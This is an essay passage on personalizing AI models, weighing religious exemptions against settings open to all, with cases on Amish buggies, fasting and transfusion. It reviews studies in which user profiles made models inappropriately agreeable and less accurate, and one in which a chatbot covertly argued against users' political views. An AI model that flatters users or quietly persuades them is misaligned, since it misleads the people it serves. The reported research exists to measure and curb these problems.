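Nobody should need a religious reason to stop an assistant from swearing or making jokes. If a company let only believers choose a solemn tone, an atheist in mourning could fairly ask why he couldn't have it. Settings open to everyone are better here, and users seem to want more of them. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders. They asked to move several at once, and seven suggested ready-made personalities such as a "wise old man" or a "business coach".

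Even so, most people leave such settings alone. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults, in which 74.8 percent of those who used chatbots at least once a week said they did not change the default tone. The participants came from an online survey platform, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than the average Briton, and the share who keep the default may be higher in the whole population.

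People who do customize an assistant mostly want practical help. In *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), 89 percent of 169 people who had customized an AI used it for tasks such as writing, coding or finding ideas, and 26 percent also used it for more social purposes.

These figures don't show how many religious users would change a default that conflicted with their faith. Such users have a stronger reason to look for a setting than someone who finds an assistant too cheerful. But a setting doesn't help a believer who doesn't know it exists, so a company that gives everyone the option should still choose its defaults carefully. An exemption has the same weakness, since a believer has to know that she can apply for one.

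### Protecting other people

It makes little sense to let everyone switch off a default that protects other people, because anyone who wanted to do harm could switch it off too. Exempting only people who can show that they won't cause that harm might still be safe. *State v. Emanuel D. Miller* (1996), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, involved eight Old Order Amish men who had refused to put the red and orange slow-vehicle triangle on their buggies. They objected that its colors were too loud, that it was a worldly symbol, and that using it would mean putting their faith in a human symbol above God. Instead, they outlined the backs of the buggies with white reflective tape and carried a red lantern.

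The court ruled for the Amish. The state had argued that drivers recognize the triangle instantly, but a traffic engineer testified that white tape was about four times as bright as red, and that an outline helped drivers judge how far away a buggy was. The state had no evidence that the triangle prevented more accidents, and its law already excused bicycles, mopeds and some other slow vehicles.

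An exemption can be safer than a general option when a rule works because most people follow it. Barry could say that if tape is just as safe, Wisconsin should let everyone use it, but the state's point about recognition suggests that giving everyone the choice would be less safe. A few buggies with tape do not make the triangle less familiar, but if every farmer marked his tractor in his own way, drivers would have no common sign to learn.

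The Amish men wanted an exemption because of their faith, but they won it because their tape and lanterns kept other drivers safe. A security researcher who applies for an AI model with fewer safeguards likewise has to show what she will do with it. The user who wants tracts can't offer a similar protection, because an assistant can't make an attack harmless to the people it targets by changing its format.

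### Protecting the user from himself

Defaults that protect the user are the hardest to classify. The case against paternalism is that an adult usually knows his own aims better than a company does and has to live with the result. A company also has less standing than a legislature to overrule him, because he didn't elect it. Giving everyone the choice treats a secular user with a strong reason the same as a religious one, and neither has to explain himself.

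On the other side, people rely on chatbots in areas where mistakes are serious. In the British survey, 66.9 percent of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat for health information. A setting someone chose on a good day may still apply in a crisis. Patten himself allows some paternalism, because autonomy requires more than getting what one wants now. People also need the habit of questioning their aims and a reasonable set of options, and an assistant that hides some options could leave them with less of both.

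The people who most need a protection may also be the most eager to remove it. Suppose an assistant declines by default to plan multi-day fasts, because a woman with an eating disorder might use the plan to starve herself. If anyone can turn the default off, a Christian who wants to fast for three days before Easter can get help, but so can the woman with the eating disorder. An exemption for believers would protect her only slightly better, since she might be devout or claim to be.

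The company could base its decision on the type of fast rather than the user's faith. It might help anyone, for any reason, plan a short fast with enough water, a fixed end and advice on when to stop, but not an open-ended one. As with the Amish tape, the question would be whether the danger is under control. Some risk would remain, but the Christian could get help without a test of his religion, and so could a secular user who wanted the same fast.

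An exemption based on conviction is easier to defend if the company can't tell safe requests from dangerous ones, because a settled conviction might be some evidence that the user won't regret the choice. That evidence is weak, since people can regret what they did for their faith. The company would also have to find out what users believe.

### Does personalization make the answers worse?

Paternalism would be easier to justify if users who personalized an assistant got worse answers. Researchers have looked for flattery, entrenched beliefs and lower accuracy resulting from personalization.

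The evidence is strongest for flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information from these conversations, and used an AI judge to look for answers that were too agreeable.

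A memory profile, a summary of what a chatbot has learned about a user, increased agreeable answers by 45 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. But Llama became 25 percent more agreeable when given the full conversations, and 15 percent more agreeable even when given invented conversations unrelated to the user.

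Agreeing with someone isn't always flattery, because the person may be right. In a larger test, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model should have corrected or questioned the user (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). They wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreement, based on 953 invented people. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even if the personality was someone else's, while a long analytical text on a general subject lowered it slightly.

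The studies counted different things, so their results are hard to compare, but both suggest that a profile can make a model too agreeable. The problem does not seem inevitable, since GPT-5.1 did not get significantly worse. Earlier work that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more flattering. If a tone setting had the same effect, choosing it would not be purely a matter of taste.

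Users may not object to being flattered. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reviews research in which flattering chatbots approved of users' opinions almost 50 percent more often than other people did, and users trusted and preferred these chatbots. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that, in five-minute conversations, a chatbot's agreement with users' opinions was central to whether they preferred it. Users' satisfaction with a setting is therefore poor evidence that it has done them good.

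Whether personalization entrenches beliefs is less clear. Jain and colleagues also had two models explain political topics and asked students to rate how closely the explanations reflected their views. The ratings rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly guessed a student's politics. This shows that the explanations moved toward the students' views, but not that the students became surer of those views.

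A field experiment suggests that such slow influence may be small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot built for the study. For eight weeks, some of them had a version that quietly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. But the chatbot was arguing against people's views, and reinforcing a belief may be easier than changing it.

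In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) showed how much answers differ between users by having 800 Americans put the same 13 questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Asked to suggest companies, a model without any personal context named Tesla 93 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent in the users' accounts. Variety is harmless in a list of companies, but it matters for accuracy when a question has one correct answer, and the users' accounts also gave a wider spread of answers to two medical questions of that kind.

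The researchers then gave the models a standard test of 514 questions while simulating ten different users. Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently scored lower with a simulated history or profile than without one. The profiles contained details that shouldn't affect a test of knowledge, such as having eight grandchildren or wearing glasses. Scores varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. These models are old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but a company could easily repeat the test on its current ones.

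All these experiments tested profiles, histories or personas. None tested a narrow instruction such as "leave out loans that charge interest", which specifies what to omit but reveals little about the user. It probably carries less risk of flattery than a profile that describes the user as a devout Muslim. But Kadous and colleagues found that a single line naming the user's faith made advice much more faithful to it. A user who wants help with one purchase may need only the instruction, while someone who wants moral guidance from within their tradition may have to accept more risk of flattery.

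### Personalization within bounds

Few people propose either banning personalization or allowing it without limit. They differ about where to draw the line.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* draws the line at manipulation. Users should know that a system is adapting to them and consent to it, and guidelines should stop companies from using such adaptation to manipulate people. This protects users from what a company does without their knowledge, but it does not help someone who knowingly asks for flattery.

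Jain and colleagues would let the limit on mirroring depend on the task. They suggest that models may be able to detect when they are mirroring a user, so designers could reduce it where it is unwelcome. An assistant might copy a user's writing style in an email but not adopt his opinion of himself when he asks who was at fault in a quarrel.

OpenAI sorts its rules by who may change them, so a user can ask for a different viewpoint but not for hateful content. Its limits mostly concern what the assistant may write or do, so they are less useful against an answer that breaks no rule but wrongly agrees with the user.

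Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a test for that problem, although they designed it to measure models, not govern them. Under their test, a model should accept valid claims and genuine preferences, and resist false or unsupported claims. They treat religious and value-based claims separately because evidence can't settle them. A company could use this distinction to let users change which values the assistant works from, but not what it reports as fact. The line will sometimes be hard to draw, since a creationist regards the age of the earth as part of his faith, but it is clear enough for the finance and medical requests.

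### Loans and blood

For the finance request, every user should have the option to leave out interest-bearing loans. Listing them protects users a little, because one may be the cheapest way to pay, but users can judge that for themselves. Restricting the option to Muslims would therefore protect nobody.

The assistant must still be accurate about facts. Suppose a user believes that God forbids interest, and a car would cost him $23,000 in total under an interest-free contract and $22,400 with a loan. The assistant should leave out the loan and should not argue with his belief. But if he says that the contract is the cheapest way to buy the car, the assistant should correct him, so that he can keep to his religious duty knowing that it costs him $600.

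The adult Jehovah's Witness who wants the assistant to stop recommending transfusion asks for more, because that default may help save his life. But a competent adult may generally refuse a transfusion for any reason, so medicine already gives everyone this choice. The worshippers in *O Centro* needed an exemption because the law forbade them to drink their tea, whereas no law makes the Witness accept blood. If a company let only Witnesses stop the recommendation, it would be stricter than the hospital.

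The assistant could instead let any adult turn off the transfusion recommendation after one clear statement of the risk. The main worry is a patient who refuses blood because of a mistake, such as believing that most donated blood carries HIV. The assistant should correct that belief and respect the patient's decision if he still refuses. It has nothing comparable to correct in a Jehovah's Witness's belief that God forbids blood. Both patients would have the same setting, and the assistant would treat their reasons much as Vallier's moderate idealization does.

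If the Witness wrote that he was bleeding heavily, the assistant should tell him to call for help, whatever his settings. Almost everyone benefits from that advice, and someone losing blood may be too confused to change a setting. The Witness does not need an exemption, because he can call an ambulance and still refuse a transfusion.
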